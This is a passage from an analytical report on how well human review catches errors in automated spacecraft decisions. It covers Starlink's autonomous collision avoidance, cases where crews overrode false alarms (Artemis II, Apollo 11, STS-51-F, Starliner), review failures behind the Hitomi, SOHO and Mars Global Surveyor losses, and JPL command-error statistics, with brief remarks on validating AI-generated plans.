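SpaceX has gone furthest in removing people from individual decisions. It uploads conjunction messages to its Starlink satellites, which combine the messages with their own position data and decide whether to move. In September 2019, when the satellites had made 21 such manoeuvres, people still double-checked the analyses.

Starlink now has more than 10,000 satellites. SpaceX (2026) told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, a 2026 Space.com article.

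SpaceX now sets the threshold at 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000, and also uses criteria based on miss distance. Its manoeuvre counts therefore can't be compared directly with those of other operators. They are also difficult to compare over time, because SpaceX lowered its threshold between December 2024 and May 2025 (De Selding, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*).

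Having a person approve every manoeuvre would be affordable. At ten minutes each, the work would occupy about 24 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day, but they would have little chance of improving the result. If all 207,152 manoeuvres had been exactly at the threshold, they would together have prevented about 0.06 collisions. Many were probably above it, so the true figure is higher, but an analyst could still work for years without seeing an alert that would have ended in a collision.

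A low threshold also makes each decision less delicate. SpaceX accepts a very large number of unnecessary burns so that its software doesn't have to decide borderline cases at 1 in 10,000. The extra burns use fuel and give other operators more movement to track. Some risk also remains after each burn. ERR Novaator's *Starlinki tehiskaaslased peavad pea iga nädal ohtude eest põiklema*, from Estonia's public broadcaster, reports that the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis estimates this risk at about 1 in a million per manoeuvre. The figure must be approximate, since Starlink satellites would move again at a risk that high. At a million manoeuvres a year, which Lewis thinks possible by the end of the decade, it would amount to about one collision a year.

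Automation gives Starlink its clearest advantage when a predicted pass changes shortly before it happens. On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another satellite at about 9 kilometres. Four and a half hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning and the predicted distance fell to 57 metres. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*, which summarises a note from SpaceX, reports that the company's tracking detected the change within an hour and the Starlink satellite moved to pass at 1 kilometre. The five organisations in the 2025 comparison decide using messages from 12 to 48 hours before an encounter, so their normal process would have finished before the danger appeared.

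In August 2026, a similar warning reached another Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before the encounter, too late for a burn. The Starlink satellite turned edge-on to present a smaller target, and the two satellites passed 134 metres apart. SpaceX blames the other operator for not announcing its manoeuvre. An analyst approving Starlink's decisions could not have helped, because the analyst would not have known the other satellite's plan either. SpaceX says Starlink encountered roughly 650 manoeuvrable satellites from other operators in 2026, and only about half of them shared their trajectories.

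### Why outcomes teach so little

Collisions are too rare for an operator to learn much from them about the quality of its decisions. At the usual threshold for a manoeuvre, the calculated probability of a collision is about 1 in 10,000. If that probability is accurate, an operator with 20 satellites that wrongly skipped one manoeuvre per satellite each year, always at exactly that risk, would expect one collision in 500 years. Its analysts would have an almost perfect record whether or not they had examined the alerts.

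Needless manoeuvres are also hard to spot, because the satellite has left the path where the collision might have happened. An operator can partly check the decision by keeping a record of the original path and using later tracking of the debris to work out how close the two would have come. If the satellite did not move, the final messages show how close they came. A "no-go" looks sound if the debris then passed at 2 kilometres, but a pass at 20 metres deserves an investigation even without a collision.

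ESA's contest similarly used the risk in the last message as the correct answer. This is more informative than counting collisions, but the last message is still an estimate and may repeat an error from earlier ones. SpaceX complains that some trajectories from other operators are physically impossible and that others have uncertainties that are far too small. Software can automatically reject an impossible orbit, but an unrealistically small uncertainty is harder to detect because it makes a poor prediction look precise.

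Simulated events avoid this problem because their designers know the true paths. Ravi and colleagues have 8,000 of them and could give analysts a selection in which near-collisions are uncommon. ESA's Sentinel team already uses a simulated exercise in certifying new analysts. Its instructors could add a message with a falsely small uncertainty and record how many trainees question it before choosing "no-go".

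## Incidents in which people corrected the machine

A satellite analyst who dismisses an alert rarely learns whether the alert was right. On a crewed flight, people usually find out sooner because they can tell whether the cabin is losing air, so these incidents show more clearly how people correct a machine. The machines in this section all followed fixed rules, mostly by comparing a reading with a limit, and most of their errors were false alarms.

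### Artemis II: a leak warning before the burn

On 2 April 2026, a message warned the crew of Orion of a suspected cabin leak while they were orbiting the Earth. The capsule was due to fire its engine toward the Moon at 7:49 p.m. Eastern time. Canadian crew member Jeremy Hansen recalled having less than 20 minutes left before the burn, according to Folhapress' *Mensagem de alerta causou 'pequena surpresa' a astronautas da Artemis 2* (2026), while Dobrijevic puts the interval at 15 minutes. The warning came before the burn, according to a NASA briefing reported by Michigan Public (2026), although some news reports placed it afterward. Michigan Public also reports from the briefing that controllers found the capsule's pressure and temperature stable.

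In Astronomy's *NASA Artemis 2 astronauts leave Earth for the Moon*, Hansen describes wondering whether the crew would cancel the burn, get into their spacesuits and try to reach home in a day or less. They could get home that quickly only because they were still in Earth orbit. After the burn, the planned route home went around the Moon and took eight days.

Both the crew and Houston could check the warning against the cabin's pressure readings. Hansen said that both saw good pressure. "We quickly knew that there was no leak," flight director Judd Frieling said at the briefing. NASA's mission management team gave the formal "go" for the burn, and the engine fired for five minutes and 50 seconds, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026).

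A steady pressure reading is good evidence against a fast leak and weaker evidence against a slow one. Suppose a cabin is in trouble once it has lost 30 percent of its pressure. A leak that gets there in an hour lowers the pressure by 2.5 percent in five minutes, which a controller would notice. A leak that takes a day lowers it by only about 0.1 percent in five minutes, and ordinary temperature changes could hide the drop. A crew that could land within hours could manage the slow leak, but it could kill a crew that had just left for the Moon. If the pressure stays steady, watching it for longer rules out slower leaks.

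Victor Glover, Orion's pilot, had also caught the false cooling alert on Crew Dragon in 2020. He thinks the outcome could have been different if the warning had come just five minutes later, because the crew had to choose between making the burn and suiting up, Dobrijevic reports. With ten minutes left instead of 15, they would have had a third less time to watch the pressure before choosing. If they hadn't finished checking, the cautious response would have been to call off the burn, and NASA could have lost its flight around the Moon because of a false alarm.

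### Orion's other alarms

Orion produced several false alarms. *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon, everything seems to be going* (Berger, 2026) reports that Howard Hu, Orion's programme manager, attributed those from the cabin's environmental sensors to conservative limits, which NASA will adjust for Artemis III. Looser limits would interrupt the crew less often, but a real leak would have to grow larger before the alarm sounded.

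In CBS News' *Artemis crew on hardest decision on mission*, the commander, Reid Wiseman, says the crew's hardest decision was how to respond to a different warning, which woke them in the middle of the night and indicated a serious fuel leak. The written procedure was to close the fuel lines and save the remaining fuel. But the warning kept going on and off, and the crew expected a real leak to keep it on continuously, according to C5N's *Los astronautas de Artemis confesaron el momento más dramático que vivieron dentro*. They decided to wait, because following the procedure would have shut down the whole fuel system. They also checked the telemetry, as *Scare on the Moon* recounts, and La Gaceta's *Susto en el viaje a la Luna* reports that they found no loss of propellant.

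The telemetry was better evidence than the flickering alarm, which could have meant either a bad sensor or an accurate reading hovering around the limit. Wiseman concluded that "many times, the most important thing is patience". Waiting is safe only if the crew can see how much fuel remains, since a large leak would drain a lot of it in a few minutes.

Orion also had a real helium leak in its propulsion system, so a crew that had learned to ignore leak warnings might have ignored a true one. Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry, but will require* (2026) reports that managers cancelled a manual-piloting demonstration to make time for an extra test of that system.

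On the second-to-last day of Artemis II, a smoke detector went off and triggered an automatic shutdown of the ventilation, according to Scientific American's *After their historic moon mission, NASA's Artemis II astronauts say thank you*. The software acted before anyone had judged the alarm. Wiseman told reporters that it was tense for a few minutes "until we got things reconfigured", Aerospace America reports, and Starlust's *Artemis II in retrospect* (2026) credits Mission Control with stepping in. Wiseman did not give the cause, but he said the crew look at what the vehicle is reporting, hear what Houston sees, and then decide together, as O Liberal's *Comandante da missão Artemis II relata momento tenso da missão* recounts. The automatic response is easy to defend, because moving air feeds a fire and people can turn the fans back on.

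These alarms did no damage, but they took up attention when the crew had little to spare. Minutes before the most important burn of the flight, Hansen was thinking about an emergency return, and four people lost sleep because of the fuel warning. False alarms also give a crew a reason to react less to the next alarm.

### Apollo 11: a rule from a failed rehearsal

Alarms take less attention when someone has worked out beforehand which ones matter. About two weeks before the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969, trainers in Houston set off a computer alarm during a simulated descent to the Moon. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, had no rule for it and called an abort, which turned out to be unnecessary. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then told the team to prepare a response to every such alarm. Jack Garman, a 24-year-old engineer in a support room, wrote the list of responses by hand. For one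 group of alarms, the rule was to continue as long as the alarms did not come too often and the guidance still looked right.

On 20 July 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were about 33,000 feet above the Moon when their computer displayed alarm 1202. The rendezvous radar, which they did not need for landing, was sending signals that took up more than a tenth of the computer's time. Jobs were still running when the next ones started, and the computer ran out of memory slots to hold them. It restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and went on guiding the lander. The alarm correctly reported an overload, but aborting the landing because of it would have been a mistake.

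Armstrong asked Houston for a reading on the alarm. Garman recognised the code and told Bales, and the "go" reached the crew less than 30 seconds after Armstrong first reported the alarm. Bales could also see from the telemetry that the guidance was still working. Aldrin noticed that the alarm seemed to appear when a certain altitude display was on, so Houston offered to watch that number instead, which spared the computer some work. Four more alarms followed, the last three within about 40 seconds, and Houston still answered "go". An abort would have cancelled the landing and sent the crew back to orbit with a computer that was already overloaded.

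The same controller therefore faced this kind of alarm twice, aborting when there was no rule for it and continuing when there was one. One person's decisions are weak evidence about controllers in general, but they fit the AutoCAMS experiments, in which people handled a machine's error much better if they had met that kind of error in training.

### STS-51-F: switching off a safeguard

On 29 July 1985, software shut down a healthy main engine during the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on mission STS-51-F. Each engine had two sensors that measured the temperature of gas leaving the turbine of its fuel pump, because an overheated turbine could burst. One sensor on the centre engine failed about three and a half minutes after liftoff, so the engine's computer relied on the other. About two minutes later, the second sensor also failed and gave a falsely high reading, and the computer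 shut down the engine.

Challenger could still reach a low orbit on its two remaining engines. At about eight minutes, a sensor of the same type failed on the right engine, and the reading from the other one approached the shutdown limit. Jenny Howard, the controller who monitored the engines, recommended that the crew inhibit the automatic shutdown. They did, both engines kept running, and Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, but one good enough for the mission. A second shutdown would have forced an emergency landing across the Atlantic at best, and might have killed the crew.

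Howard had very little time and could not trust the temperature sensors. But three of the four sensors on those two engines had already failed in less than five minutes, so a fourth failure was much more likely than a pump happening to overheat at that moment. A real pump fault would probably have disturbed other readings too, such as the pump's speed.

The recommendation also carried a risk, because with the safeguard off no computer would have stopped a pump that really was about to burst. If *q* is the chance that the overheating is real, inhibiting the shutdown is the better choice when

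*q* × (cost of a burst pump) < (1 − *q*) × (cost of losing a good engine)

With all three engines running, a shuttle could often survive the loss of one. If that loss is a tenth as bad as a burst pump, the shutdown safeguard should stay on unless *q* is below about 9 percent. Once one engine had stopped, losing another could be as deadly as a burst, so inhibiting the safeguard made sense if *q* was below 50 percent. The temperature limit was the same in both cases, but Howard could take account of the missing engine. The shuttle also had a switch to inhibit the shutdown, the kind of override that NASA now requires on crewed spacecraft.

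### Starliner: thrusters that really were weak

Boeing's Starliner launched on its first crewed flight on 5 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. The next day, as it approached the ISS, its software began to deselect (stop using) thrusters whose thrust seemed too low, and Wilmore took manual control. In an interview carried by Space Today, Wilmore said that after the loss of a fourth thruster, Starliner could no longer manoeuvre in every direction. The flight rules called for it to move away from the station, but Wilmore was not sure that it could get back to Earth in that state.

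Controllers in Houston chose to keep Starliner where it was and try to recover the thrusters. They asked Wilmore to let go of the controls, then sent commands to reset the thrusters and test-fired them. They recovered four of the five that had dropped out, and Starliner docked automatically a little over an hour late.

The software had detected a real problem. Engineers later found that heat could make a seal in the thrusters swell and restrict the flow of propellant. But the software assessed each thruster separately, and removing one after another left the spacecraft with too few to control its movement fully. People had to weigh using several weak thrusters against having none in some directions. The reset also gave them new evidence, because a test firing shows whether a thruster works after cooling.

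Starliner remained unreliable after the recovery. NASA brought it home without a crew in September 2024 and later classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

### Cygnus NG-23: a burn cut short

In September 2025, software stopped the main engine of an uncrewed Cygnus cargo ship too early during two burns on its way to the ISS. Engineers examined the data and found that the engine had worked as intended. NASA attributed the shutdowns to a "conservative safeguard in the software settings", according to a SpaceNews report quoted in the forum thread *Space Stuff and Launch Info*. The mission, NG-23, was the first flight of the larger Cygnus XL. The contributor who posted the report guessed, without claiming expertise, that the heavier ship needed longer burns and so exceeded a temperature limit.

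The engineers could take a day over this because Cygnus was coasting in a safe orbit. They planned a new approach, and the station's crew captured Cygnus on 18 September, one day late. If the engineers had concluded that the engine was faulty, they might have had to abandon the delivery of about five tonnes of supplies.

A cautious limit suited this situation because stopping a good engine meant a day's delay, while running a damaged one could have led to the loss of the ship. The same limit would be dangerous during a landing, when there is no time to investigate an engine that stops early.

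### Conditions that made correction possible

| Incident | Evidence people used | Time to decide | Likely result of following the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemis II, cabin leak | Steady cabin pressure | About 15 minutes | Burn to the Moon cancelled |
| Artemis II, fuel leak | Telemetry and a flickering alarm | Minutes | Fuel system shut down |
| Apollo 11 | Guidance still working | Less than 30 seconds | Landing aborted |
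| STS-51-F | Earlier failures of the same sensors | Seconds | Second engine lost |
| Starliner | Resets and test firings | About an hour | Limited control near the station |
| Cygnus NG-23 | Engine data from the burns | About a day | Delivery delayed or abandoned |

People usually had an independent reading to check against the one in doubt, but controllers had none during John Glenn's flight in 1962. An indicator suggested that his capsule's heat shield had come loose, and nobody could look at it. The controllers had Glenn keep the retro-pack, a set of braking rockets strapped over the shield, in place during re-entry, hoping the straps would hold the shield on. *Scariest moments in spaceflight* quotes Glenn recalling flaming pieces of the pack flying past the window. The indicator was false, but the controllers could not tell this at the time, so they chose a course they thought the capsule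 would survive whether or not the shield was loose.

In most of these incidents, people had minutes or longer to decide. The Apollo 11 and Challenger controllers had much less time and relied on preparation. Garman had already looked up the alarms, and Howard could recommend a switch whose purpose everyone knew. Preparing rules lets people do the slow thinking before the flight, but only for problems they anticipate. Orion's fuel warning also had a prepared procedure, but following it would have made things worse.

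Specialists on the ground took part in nearly all of these corrections, and they were close enough to help in time. Apollo 11 landed about seven minutes after its first alarm. When Mars is farthest from Earth, a signal takes 22 minutes to arrive, so a landing there would have been over before Houston heard of the problem. The night-time fuel warning on Orion is the best precedent for a Mars mission, because the crew seem to have made much of that decision themselves.

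False alarms are also easier to correct than plausible but wrong advice. An alarm interrupts people, so they almost certainly examine it, and it often concerns something they can measure, such as whether the cabin is losing air. A rover route with one bad waypoint looks much like a good route, and nothing draws attention to the waypoint. In the AutoCAMS experiments, the alarm was genuine but the aid's diagnosis was wrong, and many participants followed the diagnosis. A crew's success in dismissing false alarms is therefore poor evidence that it would catch an error in a language model's plan.

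These cases cannot give a detection rate either, because people are more likely to retell a successful correction than an ordinary day. NASA could get part of the answer by listing every alarm in Orion's records of the ten-day flight, whether it was true, and how long the crew and controllers took to resolve it. The list would miss any wrong reading that stayed within its limits and set off no alarm.

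## Incidents in which human checks missed the error

Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which a wrong command got past the people who should have checked it. Such a command often sets off no alarm and can sit in a spacecraft's memory for weeks before anything activates it. People wrote most of these commands, and the software on board followed fixed rules, so the cases concern review in general more than the validation of machine advice.

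### Hitomi: six minus signs

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray observatory Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million.

Eleven days after launch, the Hitomi satellite extended a long boom with an instrument at its tip. This changed the distribution of its mass, so its thrusters needed new settings. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how a contractor had prepared them three days earlier. One program produced a table of numbers for the four thrusters, and an operator had to copy them by hand into a second program, leaving out any minus signs. Six of the 12 non-zero numbers were negative. The operator had used both programs before, but never for this job, and did not know to remove the minus signs. Engineers had built the programs for their own development tests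 and had not written a manual.

The wrong signs reversed some of the thrusters' commands. The software calculated a firing time for each thruster and then, to save fuel, subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified numbers, for a turn that thrusters 2 and 4 should produce:

| Firing time | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
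|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong signs, first calculation | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Wrong signs, after subtracting −100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The satellite would fire the wrong pair of thrusters and turn the opposite way. If the firing was meant to stop a spin, the satellite would spin faster.

The contractor could have tested the settings on a simulator. One operator asked another aloud to run the test, but did not explain that the thruster settings had changed and needed verifying, so nobody verified them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that this had not been done. Neither organisation had defined a point at which someone had to confirm the result. When JAXA's investigators later simulated the wrong settings, the satellite spun fast enough to break off its solar panels, so the skipped test would very probably have exposed the error, provided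 it included the emergency mode that used the thrusters.

The settings did no harm for almost four weeks, because Hitomi normally turned itself with spinning wheels. Then, early on 26 March, the software wrongly calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour. It used the wheels to counter this rotation, which made the satellite rotate. The star tracker, a camera that tracks stars, soon measured the true orientation, but the designers had programmed the software to ignore the tracker whenever it differed from the software's own estimate by more than one degree.

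People had a second chance to catch the problem. The designers had considered an automatic response for when the software stopped using the star tracker, but left the job to ground controllers, who never received clear enough instructions for it. From 05:49 Japanese time, telemetry from three passes over ground stations showed that Hitomi was pointing the wrong way, but nobody assessed the data. Shortly after 10:00, the reaction wheels reached their limit and the thrusters took over, and within about half an hour the satellite had broken apart.

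### SOHO: switching off the working gyroscope

Controllers of the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint ESA and NASA spacecraft, looked at the critical readings but drew the wrong conclusion. On 24 June 1998, a modified command sequence shut down Gyro A, one of SOHO's three roll gyroscopes, to extend the gyroscope's life. The sequence left out the instruction to restart Gyro A in an emergency. Another sequence left Gyro B, which was used to detect dangerous rolling, on a setting that made its readings 20 times the true roll rate. The false reading triggered SOHO's emergency mode, which depended on Gyro A.

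Controllers corrected Gyro B but did not notice that Gyro A was switched off. During the recovery, the thrusters fired to correct a roll that did not exist, which made SOHO start to roll. Gyro B detected this and triggered the emergency mode again. Gyro A read zero while Gyro B showed a changing roll. The manufacturer's engineer and the operations team's manager concluded that Gyro B was faulty, and controllers switched it off. They lost contact with SOHO 51 minutes later.

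Two disagreeing gyroscopes cannot show which of them is wrong, but the controllers had other evidence. Gyro A kept reading zero while the thrusters fired and the Sun sensor's readings varied, and a working gyroscope would not have stayed at zero. The procedure required controllers to confirm that Gyro A was running and to examine telemetry that SOHO had stored just before the emergency, but they did neither. A standing rule also required a formal review before anyone declared a key component failed, and nobody called one. The joint NASA/ESA (1998) investigation board concluded that checking Gyro A at any point during a period of more than five hours would have prevented the loss.

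SOHO's engineers designed its emergency mode to give controllers at least 48 hours to think. The team began its first recovery after about two hours and its second after 46 minutes. It was trying to keep to a plan that compressed several procedures into one continuous sequence, with no spare time or extra staff. NASA's simulator had indicated problems with the plan, and staff were still investigating why its results differed from ESA's while the plan was under way. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) recounts that the changes to the command sequences had also been tested on the simulator, but only one at a time.

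SOHO is the closest of these cases to validation, because people had to judge a machine's warning. Gyro B and the fault detector were correct, but people overrode them. Refusing correct advice usually wastes time or fuel, but here it removed the spacecraft's last protection against rolling. Engineers regained control of SOHO later that year. By December all its instruments were working again, although NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998) notes that the spacecraft no longer had a backup roll gyroscope.

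### Mars Global Surveyor: a correction at the wrong address

A team can also follow its procedures and still miss an error. NASA's Mars Global Surveyor had operated for ten years when it fell silent in November 2006. According to NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the trouble began with a harmless discrepancy between two redundant control systems. In September 2005, controllers updated the antenna's emergency pointing direction on both systems, but entered the number with slightly different precision on each. A later readout of the onboard memory revealed the difference, and in June 2006 the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses.

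The correction overwrote two settings, one that limited how far the solar panels could turn and one that controlled where the antenna pointed in an emergency. On 2 November, a routine command drove a panel against its stop. The software registered a jammed panel and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation that exposed a battery to the Sun. It then misclassified the hot battery as overcharged and stopped charging it early. The other battery could not carry the load alone, and both probably ran down within 12 hours. Controllers could not diagnose the problem because the antenna was pointing away from Earth.

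The review board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch such errors. A memory readout had already shown a difference too small to matter. Reading out the memory again after the June upload and comparing it with the intended contents could have exposed a fatal error at any time in the next five months. The mission had been operating with a reduced budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that these cuts caused the loss, but thought they could increase risk.

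### Voyager 2: two degrees off

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was almost 20 billion kilometres away, and a signal took about 18 and a half hours to reach it. Controllers could not see the effect of the commands in time to cancel them, so the only useful check was the one before transmission. NASA's announcements did not explain how the error passed that check.

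The mission lost contact for about two weeks. Voyager 2 realigns its antenna automatically several times a year, and the next realignment was due in October, but controllers restored contact sooner by using a powerful transmitter in Australia to send a command to the misaligned antenna. Data began arriving again on 4 August. The automatic realignment was a good safeguard because it did not depend on anyone noticing the error. Mars Global Surveyor's emergency antenna setting should have served a similar purpose, but the wrong upload had corrupted it.

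### DART: a flight without a human check

In April 2005, NASA launched the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART, unrelated to the later asteroid mission of the same name) to approach an old satellite and manoeuvre around it. Engineers had pre-authorised the whole flight and given the spacecraft no means of receiving commands, so nobody could correct it. About 11 hours after launch, having used far more fuel than planned, DART struck the satellite at roughly 1.5 metres per second. Both craft survived, but the $110 million mission failed.

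NASA's investigators found that the navigation software kept resetting itself and relied on a satellite-navigation receiver that had a slight error in its speed measurements. The error was already known, but the team had not corrected for it. Simulations before launch could not reveal the problem because they modeled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. The collision-avoidance software used the same faulty navigation data, so it offered no protection.

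With a command link, controllers could have ordered DART to back away when its fuel use became abnormal, even without understanding the navigation fault. But a command link also lets people send a wrong command, as they did on the other four missions. Since nobody could intervene, the best opportunity to catch DART's error was before launch, when engineers could have given the simulator realistic speed data.

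### How often wrong commands get through

JPL has tried to count command errors systematically. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition of a command file error, which includes a mistake in a file sent to a spacecraft, a mistake in preparing or delivering a file, and a failure to send a needed file. An error counts whether or not it does harm, so the statistics include near misses that would never lead to an investigation.

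Meshkat, in *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, compared the number of errors each month with several measures of what the flight team was doing:

| Measure in the same month | Correlation with command errors |
|---|---|
| Files sent | 0.57 |
| Novelty of the operations | 0.53 |
| Individual commands | 0.31 |
| Blocks of commands | 0.30 |
| Products the team prepared | 0.22 |

Novelty is high in the first months of a mission and during unusual events, such as striking a comet. The number of files tended to rise with novelty (a correlation of 0.58), so their effects are hard to separate. The two variables together explained about 40 percent of the variation in errors, and all the measures combined explained about 50 percent.

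Workload may still matter despite the weak result for the team's output. A monthly total would not show a few overloaded hours like those at SOHO, and the contractor that prepared Hitomi's settings was especially busy on that one day.

Meshkat also built models to predict errors. In one, the probability of a command error was 1.84 percent during early or critical phases and 0.78 percent during cruise. These are model estimates, not observed rates. If they apply to each file independently, a team that sends 100 files has about a 16 percent chance of making no errors in a critical phase and about a 46 percent chance during cruise. A month without errors is therefore weak evidence of good checking. Meshkat similarly says that one project's run without errors might have reflected how few commands it was sending and how repetitive they were.

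The statistics also cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch, because they leave out mistakes that reviewers corrected before they became command file errors. In the model, an average of 1.65 percent of files go out with errors. That rate would result if 3.3 percent of drafts had errors and reviewers caught half of them, or if 16.5 percent had errors and reviewers caught 90 percent. JPL would have to record the corrections made during review to distinguish between these cases.

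*Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, an older JPL study, examined 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991 and classified 38 percent of the errors as human. It has a similar limitation, because that figure measures how much people contributed to recorded problems but not how many problems they prevented.

### Quiet catches and harmless misses

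Investigations cover an even more selective set of errors than anomaly reports do. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 wrong commands and stop 950. Of the 50 they miss, 49 do no lasting damage and one destroys a spacecraft, so investigators report on one failed review. If the reviewers had stopped only 500, and only one of the 500 misses had been disastrous, there would still be one investigation with much the same findings, so the published record can't distinguish a detection rate of 95 percent from one of 50 percent.

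The same problem affects conclusions about causes, because investigators who search for skipped steps after a loss usually find some, but seldom know how often teams skip the same steps without losing a spacecraft. SOHO's controllers had taken a similar shortcut in March 1998, which caused another emergency but no lasting damage. The board thought this success gave them false confidence. The board could trace how skipping the check on Gyro A allowed the loss, but it is much harder to say how dangerous hasty recoveries are in general.

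Harmless faults are useful warnings only if people report them. Hitomi's star trackers had malfunctioned 19 times before the final failure, but the control team made no substantive report of these events to the institute's safety staff. Harris and Simpson argue in *Human Error and the International Space Station* that blaming individuals discourages them from reporting mistakes and fails to identify a cause that anyone can reliably fix. Their control centre for station science has been moving toward assuming that people will err and changing the system around them.

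### From human commands to machine advice

| Mission | Check that could have stopped the error | What happened to the check | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Simulation of the thruster settings | Requested aloud, never done | The satellite |
| SOHO | Confirming that Gyro A was running | Skipped, although the procedure required it | Months of observations and a backup gyroscope |
| Mars Global Surveyor | Review of the memory addresses | Procedures followed but inadequate | The orbiter |
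| Voyager 2 | Review before transmission | Not publicly explained | About two weeks of contact |
| DART | Simulation before launch | Done with unrealistic speed data | The mission |

These failures in checking would matter just as much if a machine had written the commands. If a language model had left six minus signs in Hitomi's settings, they would still have gone through because no one ran the simulation. JAXA's staff trusted that someone had completed an earlier step, and a validator can make the same assumption about an AI system that has reviewed its own plan. The operator was also unfamiliar with the tools. People who approve machine-written settings may not recognise that a neat table of numbers is wrong if they do not know the format the spacecraft expects.

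JPL's error rates do not carry over to AI systems, because they describe errors by particular teams using particular procedures, and an AI system may make fewer errors or different ones. A reviewer can ask a colleague which settings changed and how sure the colleague is, though such a conversation can go badly, as it did with Hitomi. An AI system can answer the same questions, but its answers may not be a reliable account of how it produced the plan.

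JPL's finding about the number of files gives mission planners a more specific reason for caution. If AI lets a team send 200 files a month instead of 100, the share of wrong files has to fall by half to keep the number of errors the same. Reviewers would also have half as much time for each file unless the mission hired more of them, and they could be checking operations that are new to them even if the software handles them routinely.

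### Simulation, procedures and crew training

Independent simulation is the check these cases support best, since JAXA's investigators used the untested settings to reproduce the spin that destroyed Hitomi. JAXA now wants its missions to use settings verified before launch, and to test any others on a simulator or something comparable before sending them. But SOHO's controllers had a simulator that lacked some of the changes to the onboard software, and DART's engineers had one that modeled the receiver as perfect. A simulator helps only if engineers keep it up to date and test the combination of commands that will run.

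JPL made its ground simulations more complete for the InSight Mars lander. On earlier missions, engineers assumed that the necessary command files were already on board. *Reducing Risk of InSight Surface Operations Through High-Fidelity Command Sequence Modeling* describes how engineers also modelled file uploads, so they could track what the spacecraft had stored at every moment. Applying the same approach to individual memory addresses might have revealed the mistake on Mars Global Surveyor before it became dangerous.

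Better procedures seem to help as well. After command problems on four missions, JPL reviewed how it prepared and sent commands and made nine changes. NASA's *Uplink Command Errors (A Cornerstone Lesson)* (2005) reports that the error rate then fell. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the changes from the drop in errors that tends to occur as a mission's work becomes more routine. One of the four missions was Mars Global Surveyor, whose controllers sent the upload that led to the spacecraft's loss the year after NASA published the lesson.

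Another remedy is to train people to communicate better. Airlines developed crew resource management after accidents in the 1970s in which pilots had communicated badly or failed to challenge a colleague's mistake. The training teaches crews to share information, cross-check one another and speak up to senior people. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2025 conference paper by Goldberg and Waltz, argues that satellite operators need it too. Flight controllers for crewed missions and some NASA collision-risk staff have already received a form of this training, but satellite operators have not adopted it systematically.

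The evidence for satellite operators is indirect. Goldberg and Waltz rely on experience in aviation and medicine, including reports that surgical teams had fewer harmful events after receiving such training. They also cite past space accidents that they think better communication could have prevented. They recommend studying satellite operators at work before designing a course for them. A trial could give some teams the training and others their usual instruction, then compare how many planted command errors each group stops in a simulator.

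The training might have helped the Hitomi and SOHO teams. The Hitomi operator who received the spoken request for a simulation could have repeated it back, including its purpose, and then reported the result. At SOHO, a controller could have insisted on the formal review before anyone switched off Gyro B. The training would have helped the Mars Global Surveyor team less, because they followed their procedures and had no obvious disagreement to resolve.
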